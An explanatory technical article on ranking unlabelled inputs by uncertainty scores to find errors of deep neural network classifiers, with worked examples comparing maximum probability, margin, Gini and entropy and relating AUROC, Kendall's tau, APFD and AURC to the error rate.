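# How reliably uncertainty scores predict the errors of deep neural networks

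## Why testers rank inputs by a network's uncertainty

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, often millions of them, that a training procedure fits to example data. Many are classifiers, which sort inputs such as images, sentences or files into a fixed list of classes. An uncertainty score is a number computed from a classifier's response to one input, without knowledge of the correct answer, that should be higher when the classifier is more likely to be wrong. Software testers use these scores to decide which inputs a person should look at first. This helps only if high scores and wrong answers tend to go together, and the strength of that link varies a good deal across networks and datasets.

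### From an input to a predicted class

For each input, the last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, known as a logit. Logits can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular, so a final step called the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With k classes and logits z₁ to zₖ, the probability of class j is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* has an example with three classes, cat, chicken and dog, and an image with logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Softmax exponentiates the logits, giving 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and divides each result by their sum, about 13.1, to get probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here chicken. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is always the class with the largest logit.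 The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same constant to all three would not change them. The gap of 1.2 between chicken and cat makes chicken about 3.3 times as probable as cat.

The true label is the class the image really belongs to, which in practice means the class that one or more people assigned to it. The network makes a misprediction, or error, when the predicted class differs from the true label. The three probabilities do not determine whether the prediction is wrong, since the image with a probability of 0.69 for chicken may show a dog.

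People also mislabel images, so some of the errors that a test finds are the labellers' mistakes, especially where many networks fail on the same image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) checked the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against a later relabelling and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% of the original labels were wrong.

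### What a label costs

A camera on a car collects more images in a week than anyone will ever sort by hand. Labeling takes much more work than collecting inputs because, as *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) points out, nobody would need the network if a program could already supply the right answers. Some labels also take expertise. In malware detection, according to *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), even a security professional has trouble judging a file without running it, and running it in a sealed environment is slow. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that several annotators usually check each other's work to make labels accurate, and in fields such as medical diagnosis those annotators must be specialists.

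According to slides by the ImageNet team, their early plan had 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, and three people were to check every image. At two images a second, the checks would take one person 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break. The team instead crowdsourced the work to 49,000 people in 167 countries between 2007 and 2010.

Language models have since made some labels much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 German TikTok comments, about 8 cents each, while labels from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent each. Classifiers trained on a large set of the machine labels did better than classifiers trained on the human ones, at roughly a tenth of the cost. The researchers still used human labels to measure which classifier was better, and they concluded that people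 "remain essential as evaluators".

Testing a network requires correct labels, and automatically generated labels introduce errors of their own. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of data-centre hardware, automatically generated labels matched the human class on 66% of 9,761 test images. A tester who treated them as correct would have judged the network against a wrong label on about one image in three. Automatic labels are useful for training, but in testing they save money only where someone has already shown that they agree with careful human judgement, which itself requires human labels.

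### Ranking, selecting, and data that has moved

Test prioritisation means ordering unlabelled inputs so that the ones most worth labelling come first. The term comes from conventional software testing, and *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) carries over its formal definition, in which a function assigns a value to every possible ordering of a set of tests and the task is to find the ordering with the highest value. For neural networks, the value usually measures how early the errors appear. Prioritisation is useful because testers can stop at any point, such as when the money runs out or the release date arrives, and will still have labelled the inputs most likely to reveal errors. The network has to process every input before they can be ranked, but that takes little time compared with labelling.

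Test selection starts from a labelling budget, a fixed number of inputs that the tester can label. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues), a survey of 90 papers, defines the task as finding the subset of exactly that size on which the network performs worst. Any ranking of the inputs yields a selection, since the tester can take the top of the list. The survey found 14 names for the task across 46 works. Many authors also call each misprediction a fault, although a fault in the ordinary engineering sense is an underlying weakness, and one weakness may cause hundreds of mispredictions. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate problem of how large the budget should be. It sets a cost c for each label and a value v for each fault found, estimates the rate at which further labels will reveal faults, and stops when that rate drops below c/v. In its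 experiments, this method found 65–84% of the faults with 9–31% of the budget.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it meets in use. Hu and colleagues separate synthetic shift, such as the fog and brightness changes that the ImageNet-C benchmark adds to ordinary photographs, from natural shift, such as wildlife pictures from camera traps that supplied no training data. Shift matters for testing because new, unlabelled data is very often shifted. Byun and colleagues trained four small networks on MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits, and tested them on the compatible but newer EMNIST set. The networks had similar accuracies on held-out MNIST digits, from 97.7% to 99.2%, but differed much more on EMNIST, where they scored 95.7%, 89.7%, 86.1% and 72.9%.

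### Errors near the boundary

The boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which their logits are equal. Near it, a small change to an image can flip the prediction. In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) argue that misclassifications arise where the regions of different classes overlap or lie close together, so testers should look for errors near the boundaries. The output probabilities are a convenient proxy for an input's distance from the boundary. In a two-class network, an input with output (0.5, 0.5) is on the boundary, and one with output (0.9, 0.1) is some distance from it.

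Take three photographs and the cat, chicken and dog classifier from before. Image B is the textbook's example, and the other two are invented.

| Image | Cat | Chicken | Dog | Predicted class | One minus the maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | cat | 0.04 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.10 | chicken | 0.31 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.47 | cat | 0.52 |

The last column shows the simplest uncertainty score. A tester who can label only one image and ranks them by this score will label image C. If C shows a dog and the other two predictions are right, the tester has found the only error. A random pick would find it one time in three.

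Suppose the probabilities were accurate, so that answers with a maximum probability of 0.48 were right 48% of the time. The last column would then give the chance of an error. Labelling all three images would find 0.87 errors on average, with C alone accounting for 0.52, and at any budget no other order would be expected to find more errors than ranking by uncertainty. But softmax does not guarantee accurate probabilities. Dive into Deep Learning explains that scaling up all the weights of a softmax classifier pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 without moving any boundary, and that training can encourage this. The 0.96 for image A may therefore overstate the chance that its answer is right, and if A is the photograph of the dog, the ranking puts the error last.

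Li and colleagues show the same weakness on a toy dataset in which two classes form interlocking crescents. A score for closeness to the boundary was high for errors along the boundary but low for points far from it, including points well outside the region covered by the training data, and some of those were errors too. A second score, for how poorly the training examples of the predicted class supported the prediction, was high for the distant errors but too low for those at the boundary.

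### How the idea reached software testing

Testers first tried to adapt code coverage, a measure from conventional software of how much of a program's code the tests execute. Low coverage means that bugs may remain in code no test has run. This measure is nearly useless for neural networks. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input executed 100% of the code in most of their systems. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's neurons (its individual computing units) whose output rises above a threshold for at least one test input. The same random input scored under 10% on that measure. To avoid labelling inputs, they ran several networks on the same input and looked for disagreement, which means that at least one network is wrong.

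Neuron coverage describes a set of tests and turned out to be a poor guide to which input to label next. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that counting active neurons conveys little about any one input. Feng and colleagues gave the example of top-k neuron coverage, a variant which counts the neurons among the k most active in their layer. Every input covers the same number by construction, so this measure cannot rank inputs. About 1% of the inputs were also enough to reach the highest coverage that the whole test set could reach, after which the measure cannot help choose further inputs.

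Kim and colleagues' own proposal, surprise adequacy, measures how far the pattern of neuron outputs for a new input lies from the patterns for the training data. The distance-based version divides the input's distance to the nearest training example that the network puts in the same class by that example's distance to its nearest neighbour in another class. The ratio grows as the input drifts away from its own class, so it also carries some information about class boundaries. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) applied the measure in an industrial case study on autonomous driving.

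Byun and colleagues were among the first to put these measures side by side for the purpose of ranking tests. They borrowed from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses the training examples that would improve a model most, and changed the goal from improving the model to finding its errors. They compared three kinds of score:

- confidence, which they computed as the entropy of the softmax probabilities (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes);
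- uncertainty, which they estimated by switching off random neurons, running the same input 10 or 100 times and taking the entropy of the averaged output;
- surprise, in the distance-based version.

They then counted the errors cumulatively down each ranked list and divided the area under the resulting curve by the area for a perfect ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 100. On the four digit networks, ordered from highest to lowest test accuracy, the plain softmax score reached 94.8, 91.1, 89.3 and 87.9. The scores that take more computation were not noticeably better. With 100 repeated runs, the uncertainty score came within about a point of softmax on all four networks.

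Byun and colleagues noticed that the ranking worked better on the more accurate networks, and suspected that distribution shift caused both the lower accuracy and the worse ranking on the others. Their scores somewhat understate the drop. A random order would score about 51 on the most accurate network and about 58 on the least accurate, because common errors are easier to find by chance. Softmax ranking therefore covered about nine-tenths of the distance from random to perfect on the most accurate network, but only about seven-tenths on the least accurate. This trend is only a hint, since it comes from four small networks and one pair of digit datasets. It is still worrying, because a tester has most to gain from a good ranking when the network is doing badly.

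Two other 2019 papers did the most to establish the idea. Ma and colleagues tested several uncertainty measures on image classifiers with over 90% accuracy and found that the maximum probability, which earlier work had overlooked, was among the most effective. Its correlation with misprediction was about 0.4 on real data and 0.6 once they added adversarial images (images altered to cause errors). Feng and colleagues' DeepGini ranks inputs by the Gini score, another measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. It needs only the output probabilities, so a tester can use it without seeing inside the network.

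Later work has mostly supported the advantage of uncertainty scores over coverage. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) confirms it for images and extends it to other kinds of data and to shifted data. But the study also recommends that testers who want to find errors start with high-surprise inputs, so simple output-based scores are not the only useful option. Before spending a labelling budget on such a ranking, testers need to know how far they can trust it for their network and data.

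## Computing the uncertainty scores

Testers can compute most uncertainty scores from the output probabilities alone. Let p₁ to pₖ be the probabilities of the k classes, M the largest of them and S the second largest. The table gives the four common scores and their values for the chicken photograph from the last section, for which the network's output was (0.21, 0.69, 0.10).

| Score | Formula | Range | Chicken photograph |
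|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the maximum probability | 1 − M | 0 to 1 − 1/k | 0.31 |
| Margin | M − S | 0 to 1, with 0 the most uncertain | 0.48 |
| Gini | 1 − (p₁² + … + pₖ²) | 0 to 1 − 1/k | 0.47 |
| Entropy | −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) | 0 to ln k | 0.81 |

Three of the ranges depend on the number of classes. A Gini score of 0.5 is the highest possible with two classes but a middle-of-the-range value with a thousand, so a cut-off that works for one network means little for a network with a different number of classes. Changing the base of the logarithm rescales the entropy but doesn't change how it ranks the inputs. A class with probability zero adds nothing to the entropy, but a program that takes the logarithm of zero will fail. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) avoids this by raising any probability below 10⁻¹⁵ to that value before taking the logarithm.

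The scores are easy to sort in the wrong direction. A low margin means high uncertainty, so Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, subtract the margin from 1 so that, as with the other scores, a higher value means more uncertainty. Ma and colleagues sort M itself from low to high. Sorting M or the margin from high to low would mean labeling the least uncertain inputs first.

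Very confident networks also cause a rounding problem. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, M becomes exactly 1 once the other probabilities add up to less than about 0.00000003. All such inputs then have a score of 1 − M = 0 and tie in the ranking. Computing the score by adding up the other probabilities directly avoids these ties. The ties don't affect the top of the list, but they matter to a tester searching the confident end for errors.

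All four scores need one run of the network per input, plus some arithmetic. Gogulapati's image classifier took 0.268 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, and computing a score that combined several signals took another 0.008 milliseconds. Sorting n inputs by score takes time proportional to n log n. Feng and colleagues preferred Gini to entropy partly because squares are faster to compute than logarithms, but this makes no difference in practice. Weiss and Tonella ranked an MNIST test set in about a second with any of the four scores.

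### Scores from repeated runs

During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Normally, all the neurons are active after training. If dropout stays on, the same input gives a slightly different output on each run, and the amount of variation is another sign of uncertainty. Ma and colleagues interpret the output probabilities as a proxy for an input's distance from the class boundaries, and the variation between runs as a measure of uncertainty about where those boundaries lie.

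They define three scores on this basis:

- The variance score takes the variance of each class's probability across the runs and averages it over the classes. It runs from 0 to (k − 1)/k², which is 0.09 for ten classes.
- The weighted variance score divides the variance score by M, taken from a run of the original network, so that a low maximum probability raises it.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) score uses only the predicted class in each run, which counts as a vote. If Hᵢ is the share of votes for class i, the score is the sum of Hᵢ ln(kHᵢ) over the classes. This is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, of the votes from a uniform distribution.

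The KL score equals ln k minus the entropy of the votes, so a low value means high uncertainty. With ten classes and 50 runs, a unanimous vote scores 2.30, a 40–10 split scores 1.80 and an even split between two classes scores 1.61. Inputs with unanimous votes all get the same score, so the score cannot rank them.

These scores measure disagreement between runs, which can differ sharply from uncertainty within a single run. Suppose a network outputs (0.51, 0.49) for an input on every run. The variance is zero and the votes are unanimous, so both scores rank the input among the least uncertain in the set, while the four scores in the table rank it among the most uncertain.

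The extra runs multiply the computing time. Weiss and Tonella used 200 runs per input and needed 221 seconds to rank an MNIST test set. For a small network, this costs little compared with paying for labels, but 200 runs of a large network may not. The method also requires access to the inside of the network, and the user must choose the number of runs and the dropout rate. Ma and colleagues chose 50 runs to balance a stable variance against computing time. One of their two networks had no dropout layers in use, so they added some and found a rate of 0.2 by experiment. Too high a rate damages the network, and too low a rate produces hardly any variation. Byun and colleagues found no noticeable gain from the extra runs.

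### Is Gini the chance of a misprediction?

Feng and colleagues presented the Gini score as a measure of how likely the network is to misclassify an input. They treat the output as a bag of objects, so an output of (0.9, 0.1) is a bag in which 90% of the objects are of one kind and 10% of another. If you draw an object, put it back and draw again, the two draws match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and differ with probability 0.18. For an output of (0.5, 0.5), they differ half the time. In general, both draws give class i with probability pᵢ², so they differ with probability 1 − Σpᵢ², which is the Gini score. The draws differ less often when the bag is purer, and Feng and colleagues infer that the prediction is then more likely to be right.

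The Gini score can be read as the chance of an error only if one draw stands for the true label and the other for the network's prediction. This assumes that true labels follow the output probabilities, so that 90% of inputs with output (0.9, 0.1) belong to the first class, and that the network picks its answer at random with the same probabilities. The classifiers discussed here instead always output the class with the largest probability, so if the true labels do follow the output probabilities, the chance of an error is 1 − M. In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) describe 1 − M as the probability of error under the network's own output distribution, and Gini as the probability of error if someone labelled the input at random from that distribution.

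The Gini score is at least the error chance that the output implies and at most twice that chance. The implied error chance is e = 1 − M, where M is the largest class probability. The sum of the squared probabilities is at least M², and it is at most M because each pᵢ² is at most M × pᵢ. The Gini score is 1 minus this sum, so it lies between e and 1 − M², which equals e(2 − e) and is therefore at most 2e. For the output (0.9, 0.1), the Gini score is 0.18 and the implied error chance is 0.10.

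For ranking, the overstatement is harmless as long as the order stays the same. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with four inputs and three classes:

| Input | Output | Gini | 1 − M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| C | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| D | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.64 | 0.6 |

Both columns give the order D, A, C, B, as do margin and entropy, so this example gives no reason to pick Gini over the others.

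The assumption about true labels also fails, in a way that depends on the network. On 1,000 images that Gogulapati had kept out of training, the average maximum probability was 0.981, which implies an error rate of 1.9%, but the actual rate was 7.6%. Gini is at most twice 1 − M, so its average on those images could not exceed 3.8%. Neither score therefore equals the chance of a misprediction for a network like this one. Ranking inputs, however, only requires that those with higher scores be mispredicted more often.

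Granese and colleagues prove a result that ties Gini to the true error chance even when the probabilities are off. With g for the sum of the squared probabilities, the true chance of error for an input lies between

(1 − √g) − Δ and (1 − g) + Δ

where 1 − g is the Gini score and Δ is a penalty for wrong probabilities. The penalty is 2√(2D), where D is the KL divergence of the true class probabilities from the network's. When the output is exactly right, Δ is zero and Gini is an upper limit on the error chance. The penalty grows quickly, however. Suppose that a two-class network outputs (0.9, 0.1) for an input whose true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2). Then D is 0.044 and Δ is 0.60, and the theorem places the error chance, which is really 0.20, somewhere between 0 and 0.78. Once D reaches 0.125, Δ is 1 and the theorem rules out nothing. The result explains why Gini is a sensible score for a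 network with good probabilities, but it offers very little protection when they are poor.

Feng and colleagues also argue for Gini because it has a single maximum, where all the classes have equal probability. The score equals 1 − 1/k minus the sum of the squared differences (pᵢ − 1/k)², and that sum is zero only when every pᵢ equals 1/k. But entropy has the same property, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Weiss and Tonella point out that 1 − M has it too, because the largest of k numbers that add up to 1 is at least 1/k, and equals 1/k only if all of them do. Of the four scores, only margin lacks the property. It is zero whenever the top two classes tie, however the remaining probability is distributed.

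### An example in which the scores disagree

For example, a network with four classes might output (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) for input A and (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) for input B. The table shows one minus the margin, so that a higher number always means more uncertainty.

| Score | A | B | Labelled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the maximum probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| One minus the margin | 1.00 | 0.60 | A |
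| Gini | 0.50 | 0.63 | B |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 1.18 | B |

On input A, the network splits nearly all of its probability about evenly between two classes. On input B, it gives one class clearly the highest probability and spreads the rest about evenly over three others. Because of that spread, two random draws from B's output differ more often than two from A's, so B has the higher Gini score.

If the output probabilities are accurate, A should come first, since the network is wrong on A half the time and on B 45% of the time. As the last section noted, no other order would then be expected to find more errors. This is an instance of Chow's rule, from 1970, which Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, give as the reason for treating the maximum probability as the natural baseline. With accurate probabilities, a tester who follows Gini or entropy and labels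 B first finds 0.05 fewer errors on average with that label.

Gini or entropy can be justified only if the network's probabilities are wrong in a particular way. For example, if scattered outputs are typical of unfamiliar images, and the network's top prediction on such images has an output of 0.55 but is right only 40% of the time, then B is the better choice. A tester cannot tell from the two rows of numbers whether this is so, and needs labelled examples to find out.

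The disagreement can be much larger with more classes. With 1,000 classes, an input with a maximum probability of 0.70 and the rest spread evenly over the other 999 has a Gini score of 0.51, slightly above the 0.50 of an even split between two classes. The effect is stronger with entropy. An input with a maximum probability of 0.90 and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of 1.02, compared with 0.69 for the even split, so ranking by entropy sends a prediction made with 90% confidence to the labeller before the even split.

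### Why the orders usually agree

With two classes the four scores always give the same order. The output is then (1 − e, e), with e = 1 − M between 0 and one half, and each score depends on e alone:

- one minus the maximum probability is e;
- one minus the margin is 1 − (1 − 2e) = 2e;
- Gini is 1 − (1 − e)² − e² = 2e(1 − e), whose slope, 2 − 4e, is positive below one half;
- entropy is −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e), whose slope, ln((1 − e)/e), is also positive below one half.

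All four scores rise whenever e rises, so sorting by any of them gives the same order as sorting by e. Weiss and Tonella's results agree with this. On a two-class task, telling positive from negative film reviews, the four scores had identical results for how early the errors came in the order, 73.52% on ordinary reviews and 68.93% on reviews with corrupted text. The proof does not cover scores from repeated runs, which depend on more than e.

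With more than two classes, split the output into two steps. The first is whether the input belongs to the top class, with chances 1 − e and e. The second is which of the other classes it belongs to if not, with probabilities q that come from dividing each of the other pᵢ by e. Some algebra then gives

one minus the margin = 2e − e × (1 − the largest q)

Gini = 2e(1 − e) + e² × Gini(q)

entropy = entropy(1 − e, e) + e × entropy(q)

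The first term in each line is the two-class formula. The second corrects for how widely the remaining probability is spread. This correction lowers the margin uncertainty but raises the Gini and entropy scores, which is why margin and Gini moved in opposite directions on input B. When nearly all the probability lies on two classes, q is close to certain and the corrections are small. For the output (0.60, 0.39, 0.01), the correction adds 0.008 to a Gini score of 0.48 and 0.05 to an entropy of 0.67. Two inputs can then swap ranks only if their values of e were already close.

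The factor e² also limits Gini's correction. For a prediction with a maximum probability of 0.98, the correction is at most 0.0004 on a score of 0.039, however the remaining probability is spread, so Gini follows the maximum probability almost exactly among confident predictions. Entropy's correction shrinks only in proportion to e and can reach e × ln(k − 1), which is 2.2e with ten classes and 6.9e with 1,000. Of the four scores, entropy is the most likely to depart from the maximum probability as the number of classes grows.

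Most networks in the testing literature have ten classes and are confident in nearly all their predictions, and for these networks the scores hardly differ. In Gogulapati's experiment, the rank correlation between maximum probability and entropy rounds to 1.000. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* reports that Gini and entropy found nearly the same number of errors on the MNIST digits.

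### Choosing a score

The choice of score can matter on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Cattelan and Silva compared four scores on a scale where 0 means the errors are ordered perfectly and 1 means the ordering is no better than chance. For VGG16, an older network, the results were close, at 0.184 for maximum probability, 0.186 for Gini, 0.190 for margin and 0.197 for entropy. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, a far more accurate network, they were further apart, at 0.382 for margin, 0.440 for maximum probability, 0.449 for Gini and 0.597 for entropy.

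Cattelan and Silva chose EfficientNet-V2-XL because it had the worst confidence ranking in an earlier comparison, so the spread is wider than a tester should normally expect. Their explanation, which fits the formulas above, is that some networks put too much probability on very unlikely classes, and entropy counts all of that misplaced probability as uncertainty. Margin is less affected because it compares only the top two classes. The gap between the two largest logits, which equals ln M − ln S, removes the influence of the other classes altogether, and it scored 0.194 on this network. On VGG16, switching to this gap made the ranking slightly worse, at 0.205, so it is not a safe default either.

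Neither Gini nor entropy improved on the maximum probability by more than 0.01 for any of the 84 ImageNet classifiers in the study, but margin did for some. With two classes, a tester can use any of the four scores. With ten classes and a confident network, the choice will rarely change which inputs get labels. With many classes and spread-out probabilities, the maximum probability is the sensible score to start with, and margin is the first alternative to try. A tester can check whether the choice matters without any labels, by ranking the inputs by each score and counting how many appear within the labelling budget on every list. If the lists differ a good deal, the tester needs a small labelled sample to tell which one to follow.

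## Measuring the association, and what correlations of 0.4 and 0.6 mean

Once a person has labelled a sample of inputs, each input has an uncertainty score and an error value, which is 1 if the network got the input wrong and 0 if it got it right. Researchers use several measures of how closely the two are related, and the same ranking of inputs by uncertainty can look weak on one measure and excellent on another. Much of this disagreement comes from the error rate π, the share of inputs that the network gets wrong.

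### Five measures on ten inputs

Suppose a network gets two of ten inputs wrong. A tester ranks the inputs by one minus the maximum probability, and the errors are at ranks 1 and 4.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Error | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

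The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct predictions flagged by mistake. With two errors and eight correct predictions, there are 16 ways to pair an error with a correct prediction. The error at rank 1 outranks all eight correct predictions and the error at rank 4 outranks six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. A pair with equal scores counts as half, and *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) explains that this gives the same result as settling ties at random. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used AUROC to measure how well the network's maximum predicted probability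 for each input detects errors.

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of inputs, 45 in this example. A pair is concordant if the input with the higher score is the error and the other is correct, and discordant if it is the other way round. Here 14 pairs are concordant and 2 are discordant. The other 29 pairs have the same outcome on both sides and count for neither. The original version, tau-a, divides the difference of 12 by all 45 pairs and gives 0.27. Most software computes tau-b, which *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) defines with a smaller denominator that allows for ties:

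τ = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs with different scores × pairs with different outcomes)

In the example, this is 12/√(45 × 16) = 0.447. A perfect ranking, with the errors at ranks 1 and 2, would give 16/√(45 × 16) = 0.596.

Pearson correlation, the most familiar kind, uses the scores themselves instead of their order. With a yes/no outcome it reduces to

r = (mean score of the errors − mean score of the correct predictions) × √(π(1 − π)) / s

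where s is the standard deviation of all the scores. The two means are 0.45 and 0.175, and r is 0.55. Changing the first input's score from 0.60 to 0.90 leaves the ranking as it was but raises r to 0.64, so Pearson correlation can differ between two scores that put the inputs in exactly the same order.

APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, measures how early the errors come in the list. For n inputs and m errors, the formula that Li and colleagues use is

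APFD = 1 − (sum of the errors' ranks)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)

which gives 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. Apart from the small last term, APFD is one minus the average position of an error, as a fraction of the list. A perfect ranking would score 0.90.

The last measure comes from selective classification, in which a network may decline to answer when it is uncertain. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes it by raising coverage one input at a time and taking the mean of the risks at each step. In the example, the six most confident answers are all correct, so the risk is zero up to a coverage of 0.6. The risks at the remaining four steps are 1/7, 1/8,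 1/9 and 2/10, and the mean over all ten steps is 0.058.

| Measure | Errors at ranks 1 and 4 | Perfect ranking | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kendall's tau (tau-b) | 0.447 | 0.596 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0 |
| APFD | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| AURC | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.20 |

The Pearson value for a perfect ranking applies only to these ten scores. A random order has an AURC equal to the error rate because rejecting inputs arbitrarily leaves the risk the same at every coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes.

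### How the error rate limits tau and APFD

If no two inputs have the same score, AUROC and the error rate together determine both tau and APFD. Both results follow from counting the pairs that contain one error and one correct prediction.

Among n inputs there are πn errors and (1 − π)n correct predictions, and therefore π(1 − π)n² such pairs. The error has the higher score in a share of these pairs equal to the AUROC, and the lower score in the rest. The difference between concordant and discordant pairs is therefore π(1 − π)n² × (2 × AUROC − 1). In the denominator of tau, all n(n − 1)/2 pairs have different scores and π(1 − π)n² have different outcomes. Dividing gives, for large n,

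τ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(2π(1 − π))

For a small sample, the result must also be multiplied by √(n/(n − 1)). In the example, this factor is 1.054 and raises the result from 0.424 to 0.447. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019) gives the equivalent relation for tau-a, AUROC = 0.5 + τ/(4π(1 − π)). Dividing tau-a by √(2π(1 − π)) converts it to tau-b.

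For APFD, the rank of an error equals its place among the errors plus the number of correct predictions above it. The places among the errors add up to m(m + 1)/2. The correct predictions above each error add up to (1 − AUROC) × m(n − m), since these are the pairs in the wrong order. Putting the sum into the formula for APFD makes the terms in 1/(2n) cancel, which leaves

APFD = π/2 + AUROC × (1 − π)

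This relation is exact for any sample size. If some scores are tied and the tester orders those inputs at random, it still holds on average.

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, so tau can't exceed √(2π(1 − π)) and APFD can't exceed 1 − π/2. The table shows these maximums and the values of tau and APFD at an AUROC of 0.90.

| Error rate | Highest possible tau | Tau at AUROC 0.90 | Highest possible APFD | APFD at AUROC 0.90 |
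|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The ranking is equally good in every row of the table, but from top to bottom tau rises from a value most people would call weak to one they would call strong, while APFD falls from 0.90 to 0.70. A researcher who compares two networks with different error rates can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two measures. The cap on tau is highest when half the predictions are wrong and falls at higher error rates.

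Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, explain that statisticians know the cap on tau as an attainability problem. Tau treats its two variables alike, even though a score with many values can predict a yes/no outcome perfectly and the outcome can't predict the exact score. The paper proves that an asymmetric version of tau, known in the social sciences as Somers' D, avoids the problem. For a yes/no outcome, Somers' D equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. By the two relations above, it also equals tau divided by its cap, and APFD expressed as a fraction of the distance from a random order to a perfect one. On Byun and colleagues' digit networks, the ranking covered about nine-tenths of that distance for the most accurate network and seven-tenths for the least accurate, so the AUROCs were about 0.95 and 0.86.

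Li and colleagues tested DeepGini on several networks, and two of their results show how much converting APFD to AUROC can matter. On DBPedia, a set of short encyclopaedia texts in 14 classes, the network had an error rate of 0.97% and the Gini ranking had an APFD of 0.907. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the error rate was 11.2% and the APFD was 0.869. These numbers give AUROCs of 0.911 for the texts and 0.916 for the photographs, so the rankings were about equally good and the gap in APFD came from the error rates.

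### What one number leaves out

A ranking with errors at ranks 2 and 3 has the same AUROC, tau and APFD as the original, which has errors at ranks 1 and 4. But a tester who can label only one input finds an error only with the original ranking, while a tester who can label three finds one error with the original and both with the new one. Li and colleagues therefore also report test-relative coverage, the number of errors found within a budget divided by the most that could be found with that budget. With three labels, it is 0.5 for the original ranking and 1 for the new one. This measure is better when the tester knows the budget in advance, while AUROC and APFD are suitable when the tester doesn't yet know when labelling will stop.

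AURC gives extra weight to confident errors, those to which the network assigns a high maximum probability. A confident error is among the accepted answers at every level of coverage, including the lowest, where few answers are accepted and each error raises the error rate most. In a list of ten answers ordered from least to most confident, an error at rank 1 adds 0.01 to the AURC and an error at rank 10 adds 0.29. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive and propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number of accepted ones. The same two errors then add 0.01 and 0.10, in proportion to their ranks. For a large sample, the area under the resulting curve equals π × (1 − APFD), where APFD is the measure that software testers already use.

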